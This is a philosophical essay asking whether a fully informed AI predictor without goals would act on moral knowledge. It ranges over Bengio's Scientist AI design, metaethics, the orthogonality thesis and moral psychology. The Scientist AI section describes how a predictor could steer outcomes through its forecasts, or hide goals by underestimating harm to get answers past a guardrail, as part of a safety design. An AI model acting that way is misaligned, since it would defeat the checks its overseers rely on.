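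The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given some starting assumptions and all the data:

*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P₀*(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question, *P₀* gives the probabilities before any data, and *Dₙ* is the set of *n* records. Training pushes the predictor's answers as close as possible to *Pₙ*.

Moral claims get the same treatment, so "Torture is wrong" enters the predictor's data as the fact that a certain person said it. People can accept that fact whatever they think moral claims are. Moral opinions therefore appear in the data as they do in Wittgenstein's big book, as facts about the people who hold them. Bengio and colleagues say that if moral claims are true or false, the system is not guaranteed to converge on the truth.

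The main safeguard is called consequence invariance, which means that training may penalise the predictor for departing from *Pₙ* but never reward it for what its answers bring about in the world. For example, engineers could not favour a version because its published forecast of a bank run had come true, but they could add what happened at the bank to the data for a later version, as one more record. This removes the predictor's incentive to start a panic in order to have something easy to predict. Training still ranks possible predictors by their accuracy, but a finished predictor need not rank outcomes, so it could lack goals, as a pocket calculator does.

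The paper illustrates the idea with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, with odds affected by the published forecast. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by biasing its forecasts upwards when the number was below 10 and downwards when it was above. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes up from down, so a consequence-invariant predictor would have to pull just as hard towards −10, and it could not steer to 10 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues point out that the condition still allows steering towards 0, because that treats up and down alike.

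### Where the goals go

If the larger system needs to act, it gets its goals from a scaffold, which is ordinary code outside the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar division, in which the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their benefits, harms and uncertainty. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

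People have to define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question and do not resolve. Someone must also set the threshold and, like Rudner's drug tester, consider how bad a mistake would be. When several forecasts would each be accurate once published, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which leads to less predicted harm. In the bank example, it would publish the 5 per cent forecast, provided the designers had counted bank failures as a harm. The design also treats silence as the safe option, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. The design aims to put such choices where people can inspect them, so the need for them is not a failure. But it does mean that a predictor without goals is useful only inside a system that has them.

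Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, one that repeatedly underestimates harm and so gets harmful answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible predictors are sorted, before training, into groups of similar accuracy. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that proportion. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in ten million.

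They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the proportion making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. But errors in trained systems are often related. A predictor that mistook one kind of flattery for kindness might misjudge every conversation for the same reason. The theorem accounts for this through *C*, which would be larger if training favoured such a predictor, but the result then depends on *C* being small. They concede that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and that tests could refute a claim that *R* is small but not certify it.

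The proof also covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It measures danger by what the data make probable, so even a perfect predictor could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The fully informed system would not miss it. The proof does not cover misuse either. If an honest predictor can forecast what a skilled poisoner would do next, its forecast is in effect a plan that a poisoner could use, and only the guardrail prevents him from getting it.

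Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal. The 2026 paper specifies what converting text into facts and claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. LawZero expects to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents and as an aid to scientific research. It is also working on extensions that would act. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor and a scaffold can together form an agent even if the predictor alone is not one.

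## Whether knowing what is right would move the system to act

Bengio's predictor depends on a scaffold for its goals, but Plato seems to have thought that the right kind of knowledge would supply them by itself. As J. L. Mackie reads the *Republic*, its philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it, whatever else he wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers all reject a claim this strong, but many think moral judgement brings at least some motivation. Stronger desires may outweigh a slight motive in a person, but the fully informed system has no other desires, so a slight motive might be enough to make it act.

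Suppose someone has told the system which property the word "right" refers to, and it has worked out that the youngest children in the famine ought to eat first. It also controls the locks on the grain stores. Would it open them?

### An argument that the system makes no moral judgements

Some philosophers would answer that a system that wants nothing cannot have judged that it ought to open the stores. Their argument has two main premises:

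1. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs motivate only together with a desire that the beliefs did not produce alone.
3. The system has beliefs but no desires.
4. So nothing motivates the system.
5. So it never sincerely judges that it ought to do anything.

Russ Shafer-Landau sets out an argument with two premises. The first is motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. The second is the Humean theory of motivation, the view that beliefs alone never do. If both are true, moral judgements are not beliefs, which is what expressivists think.

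In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith presents this as a puzzle about three claims. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs about facts, they seem to motivate people, and beliefs seem unable to motivate anyone without a desire. Each claim is attractive, but they are hard to hold together. Finlay's *Metaethics* (2012) describes two ways out besides expressivism. Externalists say that moral judgements motivate only people who have some relevant desire. Others reject the Humean theory that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire. Some of them think beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves, while others take moral judgements to be a third kind of state that has features of both beliefs and desires.

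Smith tries to keep refined versions of all three claims. He thinks judging an act right means believing we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. A person who believes this but has no inclination to do the act is irrational by her own standards, so a rational person who believes it will also want to do the act.

Whether knowing what is right would move the system depends on what full rationality involves. If it only makes existing desires consistent and better informed, a system with no desires would still have none. Smith thinks that fully rational agents would all end up with the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances, whatever desires they started with. If he is right and those desires include feeding hungry children, the system ought rationally to acquire them. But hardly anyone has shown that agents with very different desires would converge.

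### Amoralists

The best evidence for internalism is that people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do. Suppose a woman protests every week outside an abortion clinic, until a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop. An internalist can say that she lost her motive because her judgement changed, while an externalist has to explain the change by a desire she had all along, most obviously a desire to do whatever is right.

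Smith objects that externalism makes good people look strange. He says they care directly about honesty, justice and their friends' welfare, whereas someone who cared only about doing the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, would have what he calls a moral fetish. But externalists can accept that good people have both kinds of concern. A father may visit his daughter in hospital because he loves her and also because he wants to be a decent father, and when he is exhausted, the second desire may be what makes him go. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, adds that a desire to be moral can lead a person to care about someone, and that this care can later continue without that desire.

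Externalists support their view with the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements but does not care about them. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink argued that such a person is conceivable and that internalists cannot take the amoralist seriously. Brink explained the ordinary link between judgement and motive by common facts about human psychology. If nearly everyone feels some sympathy for others, moral judgements will nearly always motivate people, even though nothing guarantees it.

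Svavarsdóttir's example is a man called Patrick. Wallace (2001), in a review of her 1999 paper, describes him as someone who seems perfectly good at moral reasoning but shows no sign of caring whether he acts on his conclusions. An internalist may reply that Patrick has a motive too weak to notice, or that he doesn't mean what he says. Svavarsdóttir treats Patrick's behaviour as an observation to explain. An internalist who rules out the simple explanation that Patrick judges sincerely and doesn't care needs a reason, and the only one available seems to be that internalism is true. This puts the burden of proof on the internalist, but it doesn't prove that Patrick is possible.

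Internalists usually reply that Patrick uses moral words only in inverted commas, as Hare thought indifferent people did. An unrepentant criminal does this when he tells a judge, hoping for a shorter sentence, that he knows what he did was "wrong". He is reporting a standard that other people accept. But if Patrick argues that all his neighbours are mistaken about eating meat, he can't simply be repeating their opinion. The system could disagree with everyone in the same way if it knew which property "right" named.

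Few internalists now claim that every moral judgement motivates. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* attributes the change to cases of apathy, depression or exhaustion, in which people seem able to make a moral judgement without being moved by it. Bromwich (2013) mentions depressives and psychopaths as everyday examples of amoralists. Many internalists therefore say only that moral judgement motivates people who are practically rational or psychologically normal.

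This weaker claim doesn't support the argument about the system. A thing with no desires is hardly psychologically normal. If practical rationality requires wanting to do what one judges best, the system is irrational, but it can still make judgements. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and neuroscientist, objects that the weaker claim makes internalism trivial. If rational people are defined as those who want to do what they judge best, saying that rational people want to do so tells us nothing about moral judgement in particular.

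Wallace agrees with Svavarsdóttir about Patrick, but thinks internalists were right that people normally treat the fact that an act is right as a reason to do it, and that a rational person is motivated by what she accepts as a reason. Patrick may accept that he is obliged to help persecuted strangers but deny that this is a reason to help them. If moral facts are reasons, he is overlooking one, but he has not misunderstood the word "obliged". The system could likewise know what is right without treating it as a reason to act.

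Other internalists accept motivation that occurs at another time or in another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical aid worker who, after twenty years of helping the sick and poor, decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed and seems sincere. Some internalists say her present judgement counts as moral because related judgements used to move her. Jon Tresan considers a broader view, on which a belief counts as moral if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. On that view, the system might still make moral judgements if it belongs to the community whose language it uses.

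Tresan also points out that internalism may be a claim about what to call a belief. A woman is an aunt only if she has a niece or nephew, but becoming an aunt doesn't change what she is like in herself. Similarly, perhaps a belief is a "moral belief" only if motivation accompanies it. The argument would then be sound, but we would learn very little from it, because the system could believe exactly what a good person believes about the children and we would just have to call its belief something else.

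The externalists seem to have the better case. The system could probably judge that it ought to open the stores. But Patrick is no evidence that this judgement would move it to act, and if the Humean theory is true, the judgement would not.

### Whether a belief can motivate by itself

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective's list says butter for the same purchase, the detective should change the list. Many philosophers use this example to distinguish desires from beliefs. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world fit it.

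In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a shopper buys what is on his list, while a detective following him lists what he buys. A complete record of the facts is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's. Humeans argue that no single state can be like both. If the system finds that the children are hungry, it should drop the belief that they have eaten, but it need not drop the desire that they eat. Margaret Little replies that one state could relate to two different propositions, so that a good person may, in the same state, believe that the children ought to eat and desire that they eat. Her reply shows that such a state is coherent, but not that anyone has one.

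Humeans also point out that people with the same beliefs behave differently. Two men may agree that they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, yet only one sends a cheque. The Humeans' opponents reply that the other man may have the same motive but a stronger desire to keep his money, or that his beliefs may differ in some less obvious way. The system is a clearer test because it has no competing desires, but it is imaginary, so nobody can observe what it does.

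Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that whenever someone acts intentionally, we can say that she wanted to, but he denied that the desire always comes first. A woman who knows that she will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to learn some now. Recognising that reason can make her want to learn, without any earlier desire about her future. Nagel thought that other people's needs could move us in a similar way, since each of us is only one person among others.

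McDowell holds that a virtuous person's understanding of a situation already includes being moved by it. Suppose two guests at a party notice that a shy newcomer is standing alone. Both could describe him accurately, but only one of them, the kind guest, sees that someone should go and talk to him, and she goes. A Humean would say that she has the same beliefs as the other guest and an extra desire. McDowell would say that the other guest hasn't fully understood what the kind guest sees.

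If the system left the stores locked, he would similarly have to say that, despite its complete record, it had failed to understand the children's hunger as a good person does. A Humean would say that it understood perfectly but did not care. Both would expect the grain to stay where it was, so watching the system would not tell us who was right.

Timothy Schroeder and two colleagues compared several theories of moral motivation with what is known about how the brain produces voluntary movement. They concluded that beliefs do not appear to control moral behaviour independently of desire. But May (2012), in *Moral psychology, empirical work in*, points out that this would establish only that a desire precedes normal action, which Nagel could accept. Refuting him would require evidence that the desire came before the belief about what to do.

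Even if the Humean theory is false, the system might not act on what it knows is right. Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate without any earlier desire but sometimes fail to, as in serious depression. If he is right, the system's moral beliefs might move it to act, but we would need to know whether it had whatever depressed people temporarily lack.

### Arguing with a rock

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, suggests why it would be difficult for the system to reason its way to a goal. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two statements are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise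 grants it and still won't accept the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise to cover this, then another, and is still adding them months later.

The tortoise already has enough premises. He lacks a disposition to draw conclusions from them, and Achilles can't make up for that by adding more. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, applies this point to action. He imagines a mind that believes there is a toddler on a railway track and that pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle", a word he made up. The mind will do nothing unless it has a mechanism that turns beliefs about what is fuzzle into movements. Adding the belief that acting on such beliefs is fuzzle won't help. Neither will a proof that minds with the mechanism are more fuzzle than minds without it, unless the mind already tends to rewrite itself in whatever way it believes to be more fuzzle.

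The mechanism runs without anything having to read it as an instruction, just as a thermostat's switch closes when a room gets cold. This answers one reader's objection that it would need a second mechanism to tell it when to run, and so on for ever. Another reader noticed that nothing in the story makes "fuzzle" a moral word. The same mechanism in a poisoner's mind could turn "buying arsenic is fuzzle" into action.

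Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can argue fuzzleness into a rock. Unlike a rock or the tortoise, the system draws conclusions from what it knows. If we ask which lock it ought to open, it will work out the answer and display it, but nothing connects the answer to the lock. An engineer could connect them with a few metres of wire, and the system and wire together would then have a goal in the minimal sense that a thermostat has one.

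Nagel and McDowell can agree that some mechanism must turn moral belief into action, but reply that every mind capable of understanding "right" already has one. The example of the rock shows that an argument cannot create this mechanism in something that lacks it, but it doesn't show that the mechanism has to be a desire.

### Starting with a single goal

Some defenders of objective value accept that a mind with no values would do nothing and starve. They claim that a perfectly rational mind need start with only one value, a desire to know whether anything is worth valuing, and can reach the rest by reason.

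The mind first notices that it won't find out what is worth pursuing unless it reasons well from true beliefs, so it comes to value knowledge and rationality. It then checks whether its starting value was a good one. If it had stayed inert, it would have found nothing worth pursuing. If it searches, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding something, because either something is worth pursuing or nothing is, and it has no evidence either way. Searching is therefore the better choice.

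Next the mind compares two possible futures, one in which it enjoys a satisfying life and one in which nothing satisfies it. The satisfied version would refuse to change places, while the other would have no argument for staying as it was. So the mind gives itself a desire for a satisfying life. It then finds that company and compassion would give it pleasures it could not have alone, and it comes to care about other people.

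The early step about knowledge is sound but limited. A mind that wants to answer a question has a reason to get evidence, just as someone who wants to cure patients has a reason to study medicine. The later steps are much weaker.

The figure of 50 per cent, like the advantage of keeping options open, depends on how we count the possibilities. If we split "something is worth pursuing" into "pleasure is worth pursuing" and "only things other than pleasure are worth pursuing", there are three possibilities, the third being that nothing is. If we treat all three as equally likely, the chance that something is worth pursuing rises to two in three. We could raise it to nine in ten by splitting more finely, without learning anything about value.

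The exact figure may not matter much, because a search with no downside is worth making at almost any odds if success would be a gain. But the mind doesn't yet know whether success would be a gain, since that is part of what it is trying to find out. Under a flat utility function, finding something worth pursuing scores no higher than finding nothing. The mind's starting value only makes it want an answer, and "nothing is worth valuing" is an answer. The argument also assumes that a rational mind would want to pursue anything it found worth pursuing, which a Humean denies.

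The comparison of two futures has a different fault. It moves from "I would want this if I valued it" to "I should value it", which would justify valuing almost anything. If the mind gave itself an overwhelming desire to count grains of sand, its future self would be glad of the change and would refuse to reverse it. The same would be true if it gave itself a love of cruelty. The version with no desires has no argument for staying as it is, but it also has no preference for changing and does not mind losing the debate.

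Nor is having a desire always better than having none, even if we score the futures by how well they satisfy the mind. Let a satisfied desire count as 1, a frustrated desire as −1, and no desire as 0. If the chance of satisfaction is *q*, the expected score of acquiring the desire is

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1,

which is more than 0 only if *q* is more than one half. A mind about to be locked in a cell for ever would do better not to acquire a love of mountains. A defender can answer that a rational mind would choose desires that it was likely to satisfy. But then counting sand is an excellent choice, and we still need a reason to prefer compassion.

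Defenders sometimes add that a world with minds that value things is objectively more valuable than a world without them. Such a world certainly contains more valuing, but most people would not think this valuing made the world better if the minds valued only each other's misery.

### Standards that come with being an agent

Korsgaard thinks some standards apply to anyone who acts, whatever they want. She compares action to building a house. A house is supposed to provide shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house by a standard that follows from what a house is. A builder who said he didn't care about keeping out the rain would still be building a house badly, or not building one at all.

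In Korsgaard's view, an action also has a function, which is to make a person the author of what she does, so that it comes from her as a whole and not from some impulse within her. Korsgaard argues that people can achieve this only by acting on principles that they could will as universal laws, as Kant required. They can't avoid the task, because they have to act. If Korsgaard is right, the poisoner who buys arsenic fails to meet a standard that he accepts simply by acting.

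David Enoch replied in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) by imagining someone who is told that her behaviour isn't action because it fails to meet these standards. She can say that she is happy to be a "shmagent", someone just like an agent but without the aim that is essential to action. Similarly, the rules and aim of chess give a person no reason to checkmate her opponent unless she has some reason to play. So Enoch thinks that even if Korsgaard is right about what action is, we need a further reason to be agents.

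Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can stand outside agency as we can stand outside chess. Someone who asks why she should be an agent is already doing what agents do, which is looking for reasons to act. This is a fair reply to a person who asks the question, but the system doesn't ask it. Although the system can tell us what Korsgaard and Enoch would say next, it has no wish to know which of them to follow.

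So standards that come with agency would not start the system acting, though they might matter once someone had given it a goal. If Korsgaard is right, a system that we had built to count sand would then be under moral requirements that we had not installed, provided it acted in her full sense. She would probably deny that a sand-counting machine acts in that sense, but the machine would keep counting even if she were right.

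### Bostrom's thesis and a realist objection

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The Humean theory would support this thesis, because if beliefs never motivate on their own, learning more would not by itself give an agent a new goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but a stronger desire could outweigh them. An agent with an overwhelming desire to count sand would have some motivation to act morally and still go on counting. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Finally, someone might build a machine so unlike us that it had no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense but still searched efficiently for ways to reach a target.

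Only some of this applies to the fully informed system. It has no strong desire that would oppose a moral motive, so if a moral belief produced even a weak motive, the system might act on it. Since we have supposed that it knows what is right, it must have the relevant belief, unless moral knowledge also requires something it lacks.

A moral realist may object that great intelligence includes the ability to see what matters. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, though he knows that Tuesday's pain will be just as bad and that he will care about it when it comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. The realist would argue that a mind clever enough to discover new mathematics would surely see that it is irrational, and would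 see by the same ability that other people's suffering matters more than counting sand.

Bostrom replies that Parfit's man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, since he could plan perfectly to have every operation on a Tuesday. If full rationality requires something more, Bostrom's thesis does not cover it. The thesis is thus protected partly by definition, but the definition is useful because a machine that lacked the further sort of rationality could still be powerful.

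The realist could argue that general reasoning ability isn't divided by subject, so a mind that was good at everything else would probably be good at ethics too. That may be true of learning what is right, but it is harder to believe about being moved to act on it. Someone who is wrong about mathematics usually runs into contradictions or failed predictions, while someone who counts grains of sand and knows that the project is pointless need not run into either.

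In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a more limited version of Bostrom's thesis. He argues that, with some exceptions, highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any goal. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to intelligence itself. For example, an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what they were.

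Armstrong argues that an efficient agent could have any goal, because denying this has very odd consequences. If no efficient agent could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, for example, then a human society with enormous resources and a million years to spend could not build an agent that did. Nor could the society efficiently pursue that goal itself, however badly it wanted to. In an example that closely resembles the fully informed system, Armstrong imagines a computer outside the universe that can work out the future, paired with an obedient agent inside the universe that has some measurable goal. The computer would advise the agent equally well whatever the goal was.

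This makes it very plausible that knowledge can serve any goal. It doesn't refute every moral realist, because Armstrong deliberately leaves moral realism aside, and McDowell could say that the computer's adviser still doesn't understand what it predicts.

### People who can judge and do not act

Some people with brain damage resemble a system that answers when asked and otherwise does nothing. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three patients who had almost stopped doing anything after poisoning damaged both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. In 1989 they reported on eight such patients, studied with psychological tests and brain scans. The patients were not paralysed and their intelligence was largely intact, but when left alone they showed striking inertia and loss of drive. When somebody questioned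 them or told them what to do, they could respond much as they had before the damage. Neurologists now call the condition auto-activation deficit.

These cases suggest that the ability to answer questions can survive severe damage to the ability to start acting. They don't show what happens in a mind without goals. The patients cooperated with requests, which seems to need some motive, and several developed compulsions such as counting. The groups were also very small, and the neurologists were not testing whether their patients made moral judgements.

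The case of an American patient known as EVR bears more directly on the question about morality. He was a successful accountant until his thirties, when surgery to remove a tumour left him with damage to both sides of the ventromedial part of his frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Afterwards he lost jobs, went bankrupt, divorced twice and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) tested his social knowledge by asking him to think of solutions to social problems, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that EVR, after listing many sensible options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

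Roskies calls patients with this kind of damage a "walking counterexample" to internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that they understand moral words and make normal moral judgements, but seem to lack the motivation that should follow. Part of her evidence is that, unlike other people's, their skin doesn't sweat slightly when they see emotionally charged pictures. She takes this as a sign that motivation is missing.

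Her critics dispute nearly every part of this. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients are motivated when they make moral judgements. Michael Cholbi doubts that they have moral beliefs, and Jesse Prinz thinks the evidence that they judge without emotion is inconclusive. The skin response is a rather indirect measure of motivation, since a person can fully intend to pay a bill without sweating. Saver and Damasio's tests also asked about hypothetical problems, and a man may say correctly what someone in a story ought to do without ever judging that he himself ought to do it now. EVR did want things, since he went into business and remarried, but he had difficulty turning what he wanted and knew into good decisions.

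The most familiar argument that people can know right from wrong and not care is based on psychopaths. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. In some, one person could save several others only by physically harming someone, for example by pushing a man off a bridge into the path of a trolley. In others, the harm was less direct. All three groups judged the direct harms less permissible, and the psychopaths' answers followed much the same pattern as everyone else's. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

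With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. In 2018, Julia Marshall and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 23 studies with more than 4,000 participants. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly less typical answers to moral dilemmas, with a correlation of about 0.16, and did slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning, with a correlation of about 0.10. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy would account for under 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and about 1 per cent of the variation in moral reasoning scores. Any trouble psychopaths have telling right from wrong therefore barely shows up in these tests.

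An internalist can still say that the offenders used "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. A man who has spent years in prison, often being assessed by psychologists, has had many chances to learn which answers people expect, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether he believes his answers or has only learned to give them. He still cares about some things, perhaps money, excitement or an early release, and any of these could be his reason for filling in the questionnaire.

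## Whether one must be able to feel in order to know what matters

Psychopaths have at least felt pain of their own, but the fully informed system has never felt anything. Many people will suspect that it doesn't understand pain, even though it knows the state of every nerve in a burned hand, what the burned man says about it and how he would rate the pain out of ten.

People who doubt that a being without feelings can know what matters may suspect that it can't know what pain is like, that it can't know pain is bad, or that it can't judge well about pain, for example when a doctor asks whether a sick child should have another operation. These are separate claims. A man who has never drunk wine can test a bottle for the chemical that makes wine musty, and learn that it is bad by wine drinkers' standards without knowing how it tastes. Someone who knows exactly what toothache is like, and thinks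 it very bad, may still make poor decisions about a stranger's back pain. An insurance clerk who follows a well-designed table of compensation for injuries may reach sensible verdicts without any view about why pain matters.

### Mary and the hot stove

In a thought experiment Frank Jackson introduced in 1982, a colour scientist named Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour from black-and-white books and television, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. When she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

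Many philosophers reject this conclusion, and Jackson himself later gave it up. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it without instruments. Similarly, reading about bicycles doesn't teach anyone to ride one, but nobody thinks the books leave out a fact. Critics object that a person staring at an unusual shade of red knows what it is like to see it, even if he can never picture it or recognise it afterwards.

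Others think that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. In an example of John Perry's, he believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess before he realised that he was that shopper and thought "I am making a mess". Mary likewise knew all about the brain state that tomatoes produce, and now she can think about the same state by being in it. Perry defended an account of this kind in 2001. Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He said that if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she would know exactly how blue and yellow things affect her brain.

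Suppose a doctor knows everything that books can teach about pain but has never felt any, until a surgeon repairs her nerves and she puts her hand on a hot stove. If Lewis is right, she gains the ability to imagine and recognise pain but learns no new fact. If Jackson was right in 1982, she learns a fact that her books left out, which is what pain feels like. We should not expect to find that fact in the complete record, which contains only what someone can state. The most anyone can say is "it feels like this", and that helps only a listener who has felt it.

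The doctor might also say that she had no idea pain was so bad. Mary's story doesn't help us interpret this remark, because red is neither good nor bad. The doctor already knew that people in pain scream, that they would do a great deal to make it stop and that it ruins some lives. If she had also accepted that pain is bad, she may only have learned from the stove how bad it is, or come to care about it more. It is harder to say whether she could have found out for herself that pain is bad without ever feeling it.

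### Learning from pleasure that something is good

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that people can know that anything is good only because they can feel pleasure. He begins with moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insulting him and his mother and for sleeping with her suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks this worth avenging, and Homer makes it a minor part of a happy ending. People have also disagreed about slavery, sex, revenge and the treatment of animals. Sinhababu assumes that moral facts are objective, so when two people disagree about them, at least one person is wrong.

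So much moral disagreement means that many moral beliefs are false, and Sinhababu infers that people's usual ways of forming them are unreliable. He thinks that when a subject is full of error, we should keep only the beliefs about it that come from a reliable process. That would leave us with no moral beliefs unless we could find such a process.

The only one Sinhababu knows of is introspection, which is attending to an experience to find out what it is like. He says that a person who is enjoying himself can tell that his experience is good, just as a person looking at a lemon can tell that his experience of yellow is bright. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he makes a similar comparison with the volume of sounds. He admits that he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, but says that eating or drinking something nice then convinces him again.

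People can learn only about their own experiences through introspection, but Sinhababu thinks we can extend what they learn to other people's experiences. Just as someone else's experience of yellow would be bright if it were exactly the same as one's own, someone else's pleasure would be good if it were exactly the same. He ends up with a cautious form of hedonism, in which pleasure is good, displeasure is bad, and we should believe no other moral claims unless they follow from these.

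The difficult step is from "this feels good" to "this is good". A man who enjoys a public execution can notice his pleasure and still wonder whether it is good at all. Sinhababu would answer that the man's doubt comes from some less reliable source, such as guilt or disgust. He also suggests that goodness may simply be pleasure, as water is H2O. If so, people could find goodness by introspection, though they might notice the pleasure without recognising it as goodness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that the argument doesn't help anyone who thinks the value of pleasure is a further, non-natural property, because being directly acquainted with a pleasure doesn't explain how one could be acquainted with something over and above it.

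Even if Sinhababu is right about people, the system might learn from them that pleasure is good. A blind man can learn that yellow is bright by trusting people who can see it. The system knows how accurately people describe their experiences in general, and that nearly everyone who attends to a pleasure calls it good, so it could take their word for it. This wouldn't break Hume's law, because a reliable witness's word is evidence for what he says but doesn't entail it. But the system would have to assume that people who are reliable about brightness are also reliable about goodness, and it couldn't check by feeling pleasure itself. A Vulcan, which perceives but never enjoys anything, would also have to rely on witnesses.

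If Sinhababu's argument works, it shows that somebody has to feel pleasure before anyone can know that it is good, but not that everybody who knows this has to feel it.

### Moral zombies and moral emotions

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain, so taking other people's word for it would not be enough. What she calls a moral zombie gives to charity, insults people and betrays them just as humans do, but feels nothing. She argues that it could do good, and could do harm as a hurricane can, but could not be a moral agent.

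Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it doesn't know what hurting is. Véliz says that when people consider an action, they imagine the results and flinch or smile at them, a capacity she calls an internal moral lab. Without it, values would be items on a list with numbers for their importance.

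Véliz thinks that having some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough to act as a competent moral agent. She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to help her.

She also argues that machines have to rely on substitutes for what matters. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but then it wouldn't vaccinate children. He could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would still go wrong in the next case he hadn't foreseen. This is a reasonable worry about machines that can't tell who is suffering, but the fully informed system knows who is suffering and which diseases the vaccine would prevent, so it doesn't need to use crying as a substitute.

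Part of Véliz's case relies on the Humean theory of motivation and treats feelings as what moves people to act. But that theory requires only a desire, and a desire may not have to feel like anything. Whether the zombie cares about the foot is also a separate question from whether it knows that stepping on the foot is bad.

Psychopaths seem to be a difficulty for Véliz because they can feel pain, yet many philosophers doubt that they are full moral agents. She replies that the ability to feel is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that people who feel less may understand less. The correlation fits her view, but something else might cause both the tolerance and the callousness, and people who can bear a great deal of pain still know what it is like.

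Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that a being needs moral emotions to grasp the idea of wrongness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes how Rodogno compares a being without these emotions to a blind woman whose device identifies the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colours that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why some colours go with happiness or calm, because the connection depends on how the colours look. He thinks a being that had never felt moral emotions, such as guilt or indignation, would miss something similar about "wrong". Sinhababu also ties the word to feeling, since he says wrong actions are the ones that guilt and indignation correctly represent.

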